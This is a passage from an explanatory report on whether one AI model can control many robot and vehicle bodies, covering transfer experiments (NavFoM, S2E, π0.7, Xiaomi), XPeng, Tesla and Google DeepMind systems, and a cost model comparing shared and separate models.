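The real-world tests have a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues set up 110 repeatable cases in a five-by-five-metre space, with 50 for following instructions and 30 each for searching and tracking. NavFoM clearly outperformed Uni-NaVid, an earlier navigation model. But to compare different bodies, there are only example runs on four-legged robots, humanoids, drones and wheeled robots, without success rates for each.

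The humanoid runs are still interesting because none of the machines in the training data were humanoids. NavFoM ran on a remote server and took up to half a second to produce each path, while each robot's existing software followed the path and kept the robot stable. This division of work makes it much easier for one model to cover many kinds of robot.

### A lower score on humanoids

S2E, the navigation model in *From Seeing to Experiencing*, performed much worse on a humanoid than on wheeled or four-legged robots. With the same parameters, it succeeded in 99% of runs on a wheeled robot, 93% on a four-legged robot and 40% on a humanoid. In a second simulated test, with scenes reconstructed from real video, the figures were 92%, 89% and 21%.

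The paper's only explanation is the humanoid's larger number of joints. This explanation is incomplete, because S2E doesn't control the joints. It outputs waypoints, a controller converts them into forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and a separate small walking network moves the legs. The extra joints can affect S2E only indirectly, for example if the walking network follows the path badly or the camera sways.

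In the second test, the humanoid covered 92% of its route on average but succeeded in only 21% of runs. On this benchmark, success means finishing within one metre of the destination with fewer than three collisions. The humanoid therefore seems to have gone mostly the right way but finished too far from the destination or collided too often, which suggests that the walking controller may be the problem.

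Another possible explanation is the mix of training data. About 90 of the roughly 100 hours of recordings in the first stage of training came from two types of wheeled robot. The humanoid appeared only in a 2.5-hour simulated set that also included two other robots.

A low score like this is evidence of negative transfer only if a humanoid specialist with the same walking controller and the same humanoid data scores higher. If the specialist also reached only 40%, the shared training would have done no harm. If it reached 80%, the other robots' data might have hurt performance, or too little of the shared model's training might have been on humanoids.

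On real robots, S2E succeeded in 51% of trials with the wheeled robot and 55% with the four-legged one, so the small gap between them in simulation disappeared. Before a second training stage, which used trial and error in simulation, it succeeded in 32% and 34% of real-world trials, respectively. The paper reports no real-world trials with a humanoid.

### Folding laundry with unfamiliar arms

The clearest evidence of a difficult skill transferring between robots comes from the company Physical Intelligence. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a VLA with about 5 billion parameters that learned to fold laundry mostly from recordings of small, light two-armed robots. They then tested it on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier and stand at the sides of the table. The training data contained no laundry folding by these arms.

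π0.7 folded both towels and shirts. On the small robots, the people operating them often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. With the UR5e arms, the model instead grasped the cloth from above, which suits their position better. It had therefore learned something more general than the original movements.

For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold a shirt with the UR5e arms by remote control. The operators averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never tried this task on these arms. π0.7 made about as much progress as they did on their first attempts. That is impressive, but it does not mean the model matches a practised operator, because people usually improve quickly after a first attempt.

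The model had no folding data from UR5e arms, so the folding skill had to come from other bodies or from general training data. This design avoids the usual problem of separating transfer from additional practice. However, the model had already learned how UR5e arms respond to commands by training on other tasks with them. A new arm would be a harder test, as the experiments with unfamiliar controllers showed.

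Simpler tasks followed a similar pattern. Several kinds of robot had supplied data on arranging a table, and even the company's older models transferred that skill well to another robot. Putting a shirt into a bag involved a larger change of robot, from two small arms to a single UR5e, and π0.7 did much better than its predecessors. The models differ in several ways, so the improvement can't be credited to any one difference.

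Folding also improved when a second model generated a picture of the next intermediate goal. Ai and colleagues suggest that this model, which started from an image generator trained on web data, can predict what a successful grasp would look like on the other robot. They call it a world model, although it does not take a proposed action as input, and neither does DreamZero. The result still supports the idea that predicted images can transfer knowledge from one robot body to another.

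π0.7 also provides evidence of parity. Without fine-tuning, it matched the company's specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it completed more laundry and boxes per hour. But its training data included recordings from earlier models, some of them specialists, and a version without recordings from test runs performed worse. The shared model can replace those specialists in use, but the company had already paid to train them.

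### Scene understanding and control

Cars and robots may share more knowledge about what is in a scene than about how to act in it. Xiaomi's MiMo-Embodied (2025) trained one vision-language model on both driving and robot tasks. Its technical report claims leading results on 17 robotics and 12 driving benchmarks, and strong positive transfer between the two fields.

The robotics benchmarks test task planning, spatial understanding and identifying where to grasp an object, mostly by grading the model's answers about images. A model can correctly mark a cup's handle without being able to close a gripper around it, so better answers are only indirect evidence of better control. The driving benchmarks include path planning, which is closer to control but still leaves steering and braking to other software.

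Yang and colleagues' experiments contain a small test of what driving data adds to control. The table shows how much success improved on three ground robots, compared with a policy trained only on robot navigation:

| Robot | With manipulation data | With manipulation and driving data |
|---|---|---|
| Jackal (wheeled) | 7% | 12% |
| LoCoBot (wheeled) | 15% | 7% |
| Unitree Go1 (four-legged) | 17% | 1% |
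| Average | 13% | 7% |

The driving data seems to have helped one robot and hurt two, but Yang and colleagues consider differences of this size compatible with chance, so the table is at most weak evidence of negative transfer. For the arm, driving data barely changed how well the policy's internal state tracked its distance from the goal. Their measure of this, R², rose from 0.735 to 0.740 on the task with unfamiliar objects.

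This fits the earlier expectation that driving footage helps mainly with people and occlusion. Driving footage helps much less with deciding how a four-legged robot should turn in a narrow corridor, because a car would never make that movement.

### How extra data can hurt

Negative transfer can begin with a single training step. Suppose the batch contains recordings from a car and a drone, and g_car and g_drone are the gradients of their losses for the shared parameters. After a small step of size η, the drone's loss changes by approximately:

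change in drone loss ≈ −η(‖g_drone‖² + g_car · g_drone)

The first term is the improvement from the drone's own data. The second is the effect of the car's data, which helps if the two gradients point in similar directions and hurts if they point in opposite ones. For example, in a model with only two shared parameters, if g_drone = (1, 0) and g_car = (−2, 1), the terms sum to 1 − 2 = −1, so the drone's loss rises by η even though the model has just trained on drone data.

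A larger network has more room to store different behaviours separately, which probably explains why the larger Open X-Embodiment model gained where the small one didn't. Conflicts can also arise when the data shows several ways of doing the same thing. If some recordings show a shirt being grasped with a tilted gripper and others from above, a policy that can't distinguish when each applies may output an angle between the two that doesn't work.

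Ai and colleagues reduce the harm from mixed data by labelling each recording with information such as its speed, its quality and whether the robot made a mistake. They can then ask the trained model for fast, high-quality work. A version trained without these labels performed worse on all the tasks they compared, with the largest difference in speed.

The amount of training each machine gets also matters. Yang and colleagues gave navigation and manipulation equal shares of the training mixture so that neither would suffer. But if the total number of training steps stays fixed, adding a second field in equal proportion halves the training on the first. A developer could easily mistake any resulting drop in performance for a conflict between the machines.

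Four training runs would be enough to measure transfer in every direction among a van, a humanoid and a drone. One model would train on data from all three machines. The other three models would each replace one machine's recordings with an equal amount of unrelated video. Comparing the full model with the one trained without van data, for example, would show how van data affects performance on the humanoid and the drone.

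If each training run took as much computing time as NavFoM's, all four would take about 16,000 processor-hours, or roughly $48,000 at an assumed $3 per hour. The physical trials would probably cost more. Detecting differences of 6 percentage points would take about 360 trials for each of nine combinations of model and machine, or more than 3,200 in total.

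## What companies have put into cars, humanoids and aircraft

Companies rarely publish experiments like this, so outsiders have to work out what the machines share from press releases, talks and a few technical papers. "The same AI", for example, could mean anything from shared tools to a shared running model, and companies seldom say which.

The table classifies systems from XPeng, Tesla and Google DeepMind as of late November 2026. The last column includes only sharing that public evidence supports, so the machines may share more.

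| Machines | What the company says they share | Closest sharing with good public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| XPeng's private cars and robotaxis | VLA 2.0 | Shared starting point |
| XPeng's cars and IRON humanoid | VLA 2.0 | Shared tools |
| XPeng's cars and aircraft | A "common technology foundation" | Unclear |
| Tesla's cars and Optimus humanoid | Some perception networks (in 2023) | Shared tools |
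| Humanoids and two-armed robots using Gemini Robotics 2 | One VLA | Shared starting point |

### XPeng's driving models

XPeng comes closest to promising one model for every kind of machine. In November 2025 it presented VLA 2.0 as the model for its cars, robotaxis, humanoids and flying cars (Electrek, *Xpeng AI Day*, 2025). VLA 2.0 turns camera images into movement without first describing the scene in words.

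The training figures XPeng gave at the launch are about driving. Inside China Auto's *XPeng Announces Robotaxis, Updated ADAS, New Robot, and New Flying Car* (2025) reports nearly 100 million video clips, which XPeng equates to 65,000 years of human driving. If each clip lasts 30 seconds, the maximum clip length in a later XPeng dataset, the total is only about 95 years. The 65,000 years is probably how long a person would have to drive to encounter as many unusual situations.

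XPeng also develops world models. XPENG (2026) explains that VLA 2.0 learns how to act, mainly from human drivers, while the world model learns how the scene changes after each action. The company calls the pair its "Physical-World Foundation Model", but its papers describe several separate networks.

*X-World* (2026) describes the network that best fits the definition of a world model. It generates video for a car's seven cameras:

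p(future views | past views, planned motion, scene controls)

The planned motion is a sequence of speeds, path curvatures, and roll and pitch angles. Optional scene controls can specify other road users, lane lines or the weather. An engineer can keep the past views fixed, change the planned motion from braking to swerving, and compare the two predicted videos.

XPeng uses X-World to test and train driving policies in a closed loop. The policy chooses a movement, X-World generates what the cameras would then record, and the policy chooses its next movement from those images. The Hydra-0 test with robot arms left out this last step. XPeng's results are useful only if the policy makes the same mistakes in X-World as on the road.

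The four numbers that describe a car's motion can't describe a humanoid reaching for a cup or a drone rising straight up. To use X-World for those machines, XPeng would need at least a new way of encoding actions and many new recordings.

*X-World 1.6* (2026) presents the latest version of XPeng's X-World, which is also for driving. Engineers can now recreate a real place from recordings, then change the route and the traffic. They can also control the traffic lights. X-World compresses four video frames into one set of numbers, which covers a third of a second at 12 frames per second. If a light turns from red to green in that time, averaging the frames would mix the two colours. X-World 1.6 therefore keeps a separate state of the light for each frame and applies it only to the part of the image that contains the light.

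X-World 1.6 is a family of models. A developer can describe a place with a cloud of 3D points, a more detailed 3D reconstruction or ordinary images, and each option needs its own model. The models share an interface, but the team made each one by fine-tuning the video generator Wan2.2 separately. If one company needs several checkpoints to simulate driving, it would be surprising if a single checkpoint already covered humanoids and aircraft too.

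XPENG says X-Cache avoids about 70% of redundant computation in the world model and makes the main part of the model up to 2.7 times as fast, with almost no loss of image quality. The whole simulator will speed up by less if its other parts take a significant share of the running time.

### X-Foresight

X-World runs mainly in XPeng's data centres, but X-Foresight is a design for the driving model itself. It predicts the car's movement and its future camera views together, which makes it a world-action model. XPeng's team trained it on about 280,000 hours of the company's own driving recordings, as it explains in *X-Foresight* (2026). The loss has three parts:

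L = L_action + αL_camera + βL_map

L_action is the error in the car's predicted motion, L_camera is the error in the compressed future images, and L_map is the error in a predicted overhead map of the surroundings. α and β weight the last two errors.

Most driving is uneventful, so the team trains the model more often on moments close to hard braking or sharp turns. Each moment k gets a score:

wₖ = Σ_W max(λ_x|a_x| + λ_y|a_y|)

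Here a_x and a_y are the car's forward and sideways acceleration, and λ_x and λ_y are weights. The formula adds the highest value from each of three time windows W, one just before the moment and two after it. If both weights are 1, a car whose acceleration peaks at 0.2 m/s² in each window gets a score of 0.6. If it brakes at 4 m/s² in one of the windows, the score is 4.4. When the chance of selecting a moment is proportional to its score, training uses the braking moment about seven times as often as the other.

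The team compared the full model with a baseline trained at the same scale, on 1,024 processors. The share of frames that failed XPeng's collision check fell from 0.228% to 0.191%, a 16% reduction. The average sideways error in the planned path fell from 16.8 to 15.7 centimetres.

Some smaller differences in the paper may be noise. When the team trained one version for longer, its collision rate rose from 0.262% to 0.270%, even though its path errors fell. The main improvement is more than four times as large as that change, so it is probably real. However, all the tests used XPeng's own data, so they are hard for others to check.

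In these tests, the model ran once per decision, without first generating a long video of the future. The benefit therefore came from learning to predict during training, rather than from comparing possible futures while driving.

It is unclear which customers' cars use X-Foresight. In May 2026 the X-Foresight team listed VLA 2.0, which was already on the road, among the VLA designs it considered too reactive. In June XPENG described X-Foresight as "fully integrated into VLA2.0's architecture". A later software update may have added it, or XPENG may have been describing the development version.

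### Whether XPeng's cars and robots share a checkpoint

In November 2026 XPeng grouped its slow, fast and ultra-fast systems under the name VLA 3.0. XPENG (2026) states that VLA 2.0 powers the fast system in IRON, so software in the cars and in the humanoid has the same name.

Two earlier statements also suggest that XPeng's robots and cars share much of their AI. According to Electrek, an IRON robot guided visitors around XPeng's showroom in 2025 "using the same neural networks as its vehicles". In KrASIA's *Xpeng's next chapter lies in physical AI, says CEO He Xiaopeng*, the CEO says that robots and cars share about 70% of their AI software.

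Neither statement shows that the machines share a checkpoint. The showroom robot was an earlier version of IRON, and Electrek gives no technical details. Its task was also mostly navigation, where a car's model is most likely to help a walking robot. He gave the 70% figure when asked about shared components, after saying he had no exact number. It could include training software, data tools and the programs that run models on XPeng's chips, all of which the machines could share without sharing model parameters.

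Some evidence also points to separate training. IRON has 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) in each hand, and it has touch sensors that a car does not need. XPeng collects data for the robot in a 50,000-square-metre facility that covers more than 250 scenarios, but it reuses data-processing and evaluation tools from its car business there.

XPeng most likely starts from a common model and then trains it separately for cars and for IRON. It could settle the question by publishing test results for one checkpoint on both machines. It could also say which parts engineers replace when they move the model from a car to a robot. XPeng's other published work on world models is about driving. *X-Mind* (2026), for example, describes a model that reasons about a driving decision through predicted images.

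The evidence for aircraft is weaker still. XPENG's aircraft company, ARIDGE, is developing electric passenger aircraft that take off vertically. In November 2026, XPENG reported progress towards certifying one of them but did not say that VLA 2.0 flies it. The 2025 claim that one model would power flying cars is therefore still only an announcement.

XPeng's programmes were at very different stages in late November 2026:

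| Machine | In customers' hands | Tested or shown | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cars | VLA 2.0 in China since March 2026 | Public rides in Paris | First rollout outside China in the first half of 2027 |
| Robotaxis | No | Driverless tests with passengers | Demonstration service by the end of 2026, purpose-built model in 2027 |
| IRON | No | Seven robots on stage in November 2026 | Mass production from January 2027, public release in the second quarter |
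| Passenger aircraft | No certified aircraft yet | Certification flight tests | Certification and further tests in the United Arab Emirates |

The private cars use VLA 2.0 as driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road at all times. XPENG reports that accident claims in China have fallen by 13.93% since the rollout, but it gives no comparison with similar cars that lack VLA 2.0. Better emergency braking, different drivers or a change in the weather could also explain part of the fall.

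XPeng has already delayed its other machines. In November 2025 it planned to launch three purpose-built robotaxis in 2026, but the first is now due in 2027. Tesla Mag's *XPENG repousse la production de masse de son robot IRON à 2027* (2026) points out that XPeng changed its date for IRON's mass production from the end of 2026 to 2027 within nine days. A delay of a few weeks is minor for a product this complicated. Because of these delays, VLA 2.0 has so far been tested in large numbers outside the company only in XPeng's cars.

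### Tesla's networks for cars and Optimus

Tesla began describing a common foundation for cars and robots before XPeng did with VLA 2.0. Ashok Elluswamy, who worked on Tesla's driving software, gave the most useful details in a conference talk, Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote*. At the time, about 400,000 cars in the United States and Canada had the driving software.

One part of it was an occupancy network, which divides the space around the car into small boxes and predicts, for each one, the probability that something is in it and how that thing is moving. The network can detect an object, such as a fallen mattress, without having a category for it. This is just as useful for a robot walking through a factory.

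Elluswamy said that Tesla's cars and robot already shared the occupancy network and "a few of the networks". This is a stronger claim than shared tools, but it could mean either that Tesla installed the same trained parameters in both machines or that it trained the same design separately for each. In answer to a question, Elluswamy added that the car and the robot could use boxes of different sizes, which would require at least some different settings and possibly different output layers.

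Elluswamy also showed a learned simulator that predicts video for all eight of a car's cameras. Tesla's team gave it the same past video with two different instructions, to stay in the lane and to change lanes, and it produced a different future for each. Its predictions therefore depend on the action, which is the basic requirement for a world model. However, Elluswamy showed only examples and described the design as work in progress, so the talk is not evidence that the predictions were accurate. Even if Tesla also trained Optimus in this simulator, the car and the robot would share only a tool unless their policies also shared parameters.

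In 2023 Elluswamy wanted to extend the shared networks to every task, including recognising lanes and vehicles, so that a robot that walked up to a road would understand the traffic. It is hard to tell from Tesla's website how far the company has got. Tesla's *AI & Robotics*, an undated page, presents AI for vision and planning as the only way to achieve both self-driving and two-legged robots, but does not claim that the two share parameters. It describes a driving system of 48 networks that take 70,000 processor-hours to train, though this description probably predates Tesla's current software.

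Tesla's cars are much further along than its humanoid. Tesla's Fremont factory has built its first production-quality Optimus robots, according to Tesla Mag, which cites the company's shareholder letter of October 2026. Tesla aims to deliver robots to outside customers in late 2027. Elon Musk has called Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made", according to Asianet Newsable's *XPEV Jumps In Hong Kong* (2026). He was talking about making the robot's body, which a shared model does little to simplify.

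### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind sells neither cars nor aircraft, and its latest robotics models cover a narrower range of machines than XPeng's announcements. But it has published more about what happens when a model moves to a new robot. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces three models:

| Model | What it does | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
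| Gemini Robotics 2 | A VLA that controls humanoids and other two-armed robots | Early-access partners |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | A smaller VLA that runs on the robot | Early-access partners |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Plans tasks, follows their progress and directs the VLA | Developers, through Google AI Studio |

Gemini Robotics 2 can control the whole body of Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. In one demonstration, the robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it on a low shelf. The same model also controls the Franka Duo, a pair of robot arms with two-fingered grippers.

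Parada clearly says the model covers these robots, but does not say whether the humanoid and the arms use one checkpoint or separately fine-tuned copies. On its *Gemini Robotics 2* product page, Google DeepMind also promises control of "any type of robot, from bi-arms to full humanoids". "From bi-arms to full humanoids" is more accurate than "any type of robot", since the robots in DeepMind's examples all have arms and do similar household or workshop tasks.

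Performance depends heavily on the task and the hand. *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article by the software vendor eesel AI, gives figures from DeepMind's charts. The Franka Duo succeeded in 89.6% of attempts at inserting an object precisely. A five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom succeeded in 40% of attempts with a ziplock bag and 36% of attempts at screwing in an object. DeepMind describes work with several fingers as "challenging".

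The article concludes that the more complicated hand did worse on fine work. That may be true, but the comparison is unfair because sealing a bag and inserting a part are different tasks. A better test would use the same object and the same amount of training data for both hands.

For a new two-armed robot, Parada says that On-Device 2 needs only a few hours of adaptation, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card, gives success rates on two robots that the developers introduced only in the last stage of training:

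| Robot and model | Success with least data | Success with most data |
|---|---|---|
| SO101, On-Device 1 | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| SO101, On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate, On-Device 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate, On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

The new model learned much more from the extra data than its predecessor did, but it still failed in almost half of the attempts on the SO101 and a quarter of those on the Dexmate. DeepMind measures the data in average hours per task, so a robot that has to learn 20 tasks could need far more than "a few hours" in total.

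The developers trained the model further for each new robot, so these results are evidence only of a shared starting point. The improvement over On-Device 1 could come from transfer between robot bodies, but it could also come from a better underlying language model or training method.

Gemini Robotics 2 makes Apollo 2 walk, but the model that adapts quickly is On-Device 2, which is based on DeepMind's smaller Gemma models. Its developers tested it mainly on standing robots with two arms. The model card lists robots with many degrees of freedom as a known weakness and excludes the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control from its scope. The SO101 and Dexmate figures therefore can't show how quickly Gemini Robotics 2 would learn to control a new humanoid.

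ER 2 might involve a closer form of sharing. It can get different types of robots to work together on one task, so a single running copy could plan for a humanoid and a pair of arms at the same time, even if each robot had its own VLA. Parada does not explain whether the robots use one copy of ER 2 or several that exchange messages.

ER 2 can also interrupt the VLA. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that in DeepMind's own tests, ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came close and let it continue once the area was clear. To judge how reliable this is, a buyer would need to know how often ER 2 misses a person and how long the robot takes to stop.

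## When one shared model costs less than several separate ones

Companies promise one model for several kinds of machine because training a large model is expensive, and sharing it lets them pay for most of that work once. Whether they save money overall depends on how much work each machine still needs and how much a larger model adds to the price of each machine.

### A simple cost model

With separate development, a company pays the full cost of a model for each kind of machine:

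separate cost = Σᵢ (Tᵢ + Dᵢ + Vᵢ)

For machine i, Tᵢ is the cost of training, including the engineers' pay, Dᵢ is the cost of data and Vᵢ is the cost of testing. With a shared model, the company pays:

shared cost = S + Σᵢ (Hᵢ + dᵢ + vᵢ) + Σᵢ hᵢnᵢ

S is the cost of one larger training run and its data. Each type of machine still needs an action head (Hᵢ), some data of its own (dᵢ) and its own testing (vᵢ). The last term is the cost of extra computing hardware, where hᵢ is the extra cost per machine and nᵢ is the number of machines sold. A shared model is usually larger than a specialist, so it may need more memory or a faster chip.

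The figures in this example are invented. Separate models for a van, a humanoid and a drone cost $100 million each, or $300 million in total. A shared model costs $160 million plus $10 million for each body, or $190 million, which saves $110 million. If the shared model requires an extra $200 of hardware in every machine, the saving is gone after 550,000 machines ($110 million / $200).

The number of bodies makes a large difference:

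| Bodies | Separate models | Shared model | Saving before hardware | Machines at which $200 each uses up the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $170 million | −$70 million | None |
| 2 | $200 million | $180 million | $20 million | 100,000 |
| 3 | $300 million | $190 million | $110 million | 550,000 |
| 4 | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million | 1,000,000 |

A company with only one kind of machine would spend an extra $70 million on generality it doesn't use. The table probably underestimates the cost of sharing in its bottom rows, where the model covers the most kinds of machine, because it assumes the large training run costs $160 million regardless of how many kinds there are.

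Humanoid makers are far from shipping 550,000 machines, the threshold in the example. Nayler and Vickery (2026) write in *Robots*, a venture investor's report, that the humanoid company Figure had shipped about 150 robots in total when investors valued it at $39 billion. Candelon and Asséo (2026) write in *The jagged frontier gets a body* that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total. That makes about 600,000 worldwide, so the threshold is close to a full year of global industrial robot installations.

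A large carmaker could quickly sell enough machines for the extra hardware to cost more than sharing a model saves, but its cars may already contain a computer powerful enough to run the shared model. Suppose the company sells 500,000 vans, 50,000 drones and 10,000 humanoids. If all of them need the extra hardware, it costs $112 million and sharing loses money. If the vans don't need it, the hardware costs $12 million and the company keeps most of the saving.

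Hardware also lasts longer than software, so a van can receive more than one generation of the model. With two generations, the extra $200 per van is still a one-time cost, but the company saves $110 million on each generation, so the threshold doubles to 1.1 million machines.

### Negative transfer and repeated testing

So far the example has assumed that the shared model controls each machine as well as a model built only for that machine. Suppose instead that the van and drone data make it worse at controlling the humanoid, and engineers spend another $30 million on humanoid data and fine-tuning to fix this. The saving falls to $80 million. If the company builds a separate humanoid model instead, it spends $290 million in total and saves only $10 million. If it tries the extra work first and then has to build the separate model anyway, it spends $320 million, which is $20 million more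 than if it had built separate models from the start.

Keeping a slightly worse model can cost more than fixing it. If a humanoid attempts 100 tasks a day and fails two more of them than it would with a specialist model, and each failure takes up a dollar of a worker's time, the extra failures cost about $730 per robot per year. That is more than three times the cost of the extra hardware.

Testing costs recur because companies keep updating their models. Suppose that each of K machines needs u improvements over the model's life, and that one round of testing costs t per machine. With separate models, an improvement to the van's model requires a test of the van only. An improvement that changes the shared parameters requires a test of every machine that will install it. If the company releases each improvement as soon as it is ready, the extra cost is:

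extra testing = K²ut − Kut = K(K − 1)ut

With three machines, four improvements for each and $2 million per round, this adds $48 million. At $5 million per round it adds $120 million, and sharing costs more than separate models even before counting the cost of chips. The company can avoid much of this cost by combining improvements into joint releases or changing only a head, unless regulators require more. But an urgent fix to the van's braking can't wait for the drone team's next release.

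| Change to the three-machine example | Saving before hardware | Machines at which $200 each uses up the saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $110 million | 550,000 |
| $30 million of extra work on the humanoid | $80 million | 400,000 |
| Separate humanoid model instead of the extra work | $10 million | 50,000 |
| Separate humanoid model after the extra work fails | −$20 million | None |
| Repeated testing at $2 million per round | $62 million | 310,000 |
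| Repeated testing at $5 million per round | −$10 million | None |

Pretraining one model and fine-tuning a separate copy for each type of machine may therefore cost less than using one checkpoint for all of them. Suppose that fine-tuning adds $5 million per type. The company saves $95 million instead of $110 million, but it can update the van without retesting the drone. It can also shrink each copy to fit the machine's computer, which may remove the $200 cost. In this example, separate copies cost less once repeated testing of a shared checkpoint would exceed $15 million, although a flaw from pretraining would need a separate repair in each copy.

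### What data and training cost in practice

Published figures make it possible to check some of these terms, but companies seldom publish prices. They are more open about quantities.

Robot data is expensive because people have to produce most of it in real time. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that warehouses in China and the United States pay people to generate training data, and that eight hours of this tedious work yields only eight hours of data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*).

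Teaching a robot one task from scratch can take hundreds of hours of demonstrations. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), an open VLA, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi collected 338 hours of remote-controlled demonstrations of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels. Its successor, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), shows how a large shared investment can reduce that work.

Xiaomi first trained the new model on more than 100,000 hours of people doing tasks with hand-held grippers. These record robot-like gripper movements without a robot, so they are much easier to take into homes, shops and factories. An existing AI model labelled the whole collection in about two weeks by describing what changed in each short clip. A person watching at normal speed for 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years.

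A second stage used about 10,000 hours of data to connect these skills to robot bodies and ordinary instructions. More than 7,200 of those hours came from Xiaomi's own two-armed and mobile robots. Finally, the team fine-tuned the model on four tasks that were absent from its own robot data, and compared it with π0.5, the VLA from Physical Intelligence. ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) lists the success rates:

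| Task | Xiaomi, less data | π0.5, less data | Xiaomi, more data | π0.5, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Refilling a printer | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Loading laundry | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Packing a box | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

With an average of nine hours of demonstrations per task ("less data"), Xiaomi's model did better than π0.5 did with 36 hours ("more data"). The pretraining therefore seems to have replaced at least 27 hours of demonstrations per task.

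Xiaomi ran these tests itself, with ten trials for each task. The 35-point difference in the averages is unlikely to be chance, with 30 successes against 16 in 40 trials each. Results for single tasks are much less certain, as the apparent drop in printer refilling with more data suggests. Xiaomi's model had also probably already trained on the kind of robot used in the tests, an advantage that has little to do with scale. The model is a VLA for arms and mobile robots with arms, so the results can't show what a world model for cars and drones would save.

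Another Xiaomi experiment is more useful for working out how much shared data is worth buying. The team varied the pretraining data, put each version of the model through the same second stage of training, and tested it on familiar tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. The last column uses an assumed cost of $30 per hour of data, including the worker, the device and supervision.

| Pretraining data | Success | Cost of each percentage point gained since the row above |
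|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | |
| 2,500 hours | 53% | About $2,800 |
| 10,000 hours | 69% | About $14,000 |
| 20,000 hours | 75% | $50,000 |

Each further percentage point of success cost more than the last, but a company that plans to sell thousands of robots could easily afford even the most expensive ones. Success also rose with model size, from 61% with 2.6 billion parameters to 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion. The last increase doubles the size of the model for four percentage points, and every robot would have to carry the hardware to run it.

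At the same assumed price, all 100,000 hours would cost $3 million. If an hour on a real robot costs $100, Xiaomi's own robot data adds about $0.7 million. Computing can cost less than the data. At $3 per processor-hour, training would cost about $12,000 for NavFoM and $210,000 for Tesla's driving networks, excluding failed experiments.

These costs are all far below the $100 million in the example. Salaries and testing probably account for much of the gap in a real company. A team of 60 people, roughly the size of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, would cost $15 million a year at an assumed $250,000 each. For a research-scale robot model, every development cost in the example could easily be ten times too high. Sharing would then save only $11 million, and $200 of extra hardware per machine would use that up after 55,000 machines.

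A world model might also lower testing costs if engineers trust its predictions enough to replace some physical trials. Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University sees world models as a faster and cheaper path to "physical AI", according to O'Brien. The robot-arm predictions described earlier are encouraging, but nobody appears to have published how much money such a model saved on a finished product.

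### Cheap data for cars, expensive data for hands

The cost of data varies greatly between machines. Customers' cars can record data as they drive, so an extra hour costs a carmaker little beyond transmission and storage. For a humanoid, an extra hour of shirt-folding data requires someone to fold shirts specifically to produce it.

Video games are another cheap source of training data. The start-up General Intuition trains on millions of hours of gameplay from Medal.tv, a sister service where players record and share clips. The recordings include every button press, which gives the model the action data that ordinary web video lacks. An investor in the company says the model needs only a few minutes of adaptation to control a robot dog, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes.

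The method works for machines that a person could steer with a game controller, such as four-legged robots, wheeled vehicles and drones, but it doesn't suit most humanoids. This weakens the economic case for one model that covers all of them. Data on moving through space is cheap and plentiful, but data on using hands is expensive, and the transfer experiments give little reason to expect that more driving data would reduce the need for demonstrations of grasping.

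### Gervet's case for building one robot

Théophile Gervet, co-founder and president of Genesis AI, draws the opposite conclusion from the shortage of data. In Journal du Net's interview *Théophile Gervet (Genesis AI)* (2026), he says the company had to build its own robot and take a "full stack" approach, developing the hardware, data-collection equipment and model together. The interview followed the launch of Eno, the company's first robot.

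He explains his reasons most clearly in Genesis AI's press release for its model, GENE-26.5. "By controlling every layer, we can build a cohesive system," he says. He adds that this control gives the company access to much more data, and that data ultimately determines what a foundation model can do.

The robot's hand, which has the same form as a human hand, is central to this argument. Workers wear a matching glove with touch sensors, so their finger movements correspond directly to the robot's. Engineers can therefore skip much of the conversion that makes mixed robot data troublesome. In IBM's *Why AI’s next frontier is learning to grip a tomato*, another Genesis executive, Vivian Sun, calls data "the biggest bottleneck that everybody faces".

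FrenchWeb's *GENESIS AI veut apprendre aux robots les gestes humains à grande échelle* reports the company's claim that the glove costs a hundredth as much as existing devices. That price may matter less than who pays the wearer. AFP's *La start-up Genesis AI dévoile son premier modèle pour robots* reports that Genesis plans to give gloves to employees of industrial partners, who will record data while doing their normal jobs. Eight hours of work would still yield eight hours of data, along with the usual production. A laboratory technician can use a pipette while wearing the gloves, but could hardly do so while holding a pair of robot grippers.

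Gervet specialises in one body rather than one task. Genesis's own demonstration videos show GENE-26.5 cooking eggs, playing the piano and handling a pipette. In the cost model, he accepts having only one body and tries to cut the cost of its data. In the example, three bodies with a shared model cost $190 million, or about $63 million each. A company with one body matches that if better data cuts the cost of a separate model from $100 million to $63 million, and it has no other machines to retest.

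The strategy is expensive because Genesis also has to design and manufacture a robot. AFP reports that the company raised $105 million in 2025. In the example, that amount would buy one specialist model and leave almost nothing for the robot. Sales of one product also have to cover all of these costs. If customers prefer another company's robot, Genesis can't sell them its model without weakening the advantage of the matching hand.

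### The reply from companies that build general models

Physical Intelligence builds models for many robots but sells none of its own design. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, the company describes the same data shortage that Gervet does. No ready-made collection of robot actions existed, so the company had to create one. But Physical Intelligence collects data from many robots, so that one collection can serve all of them.

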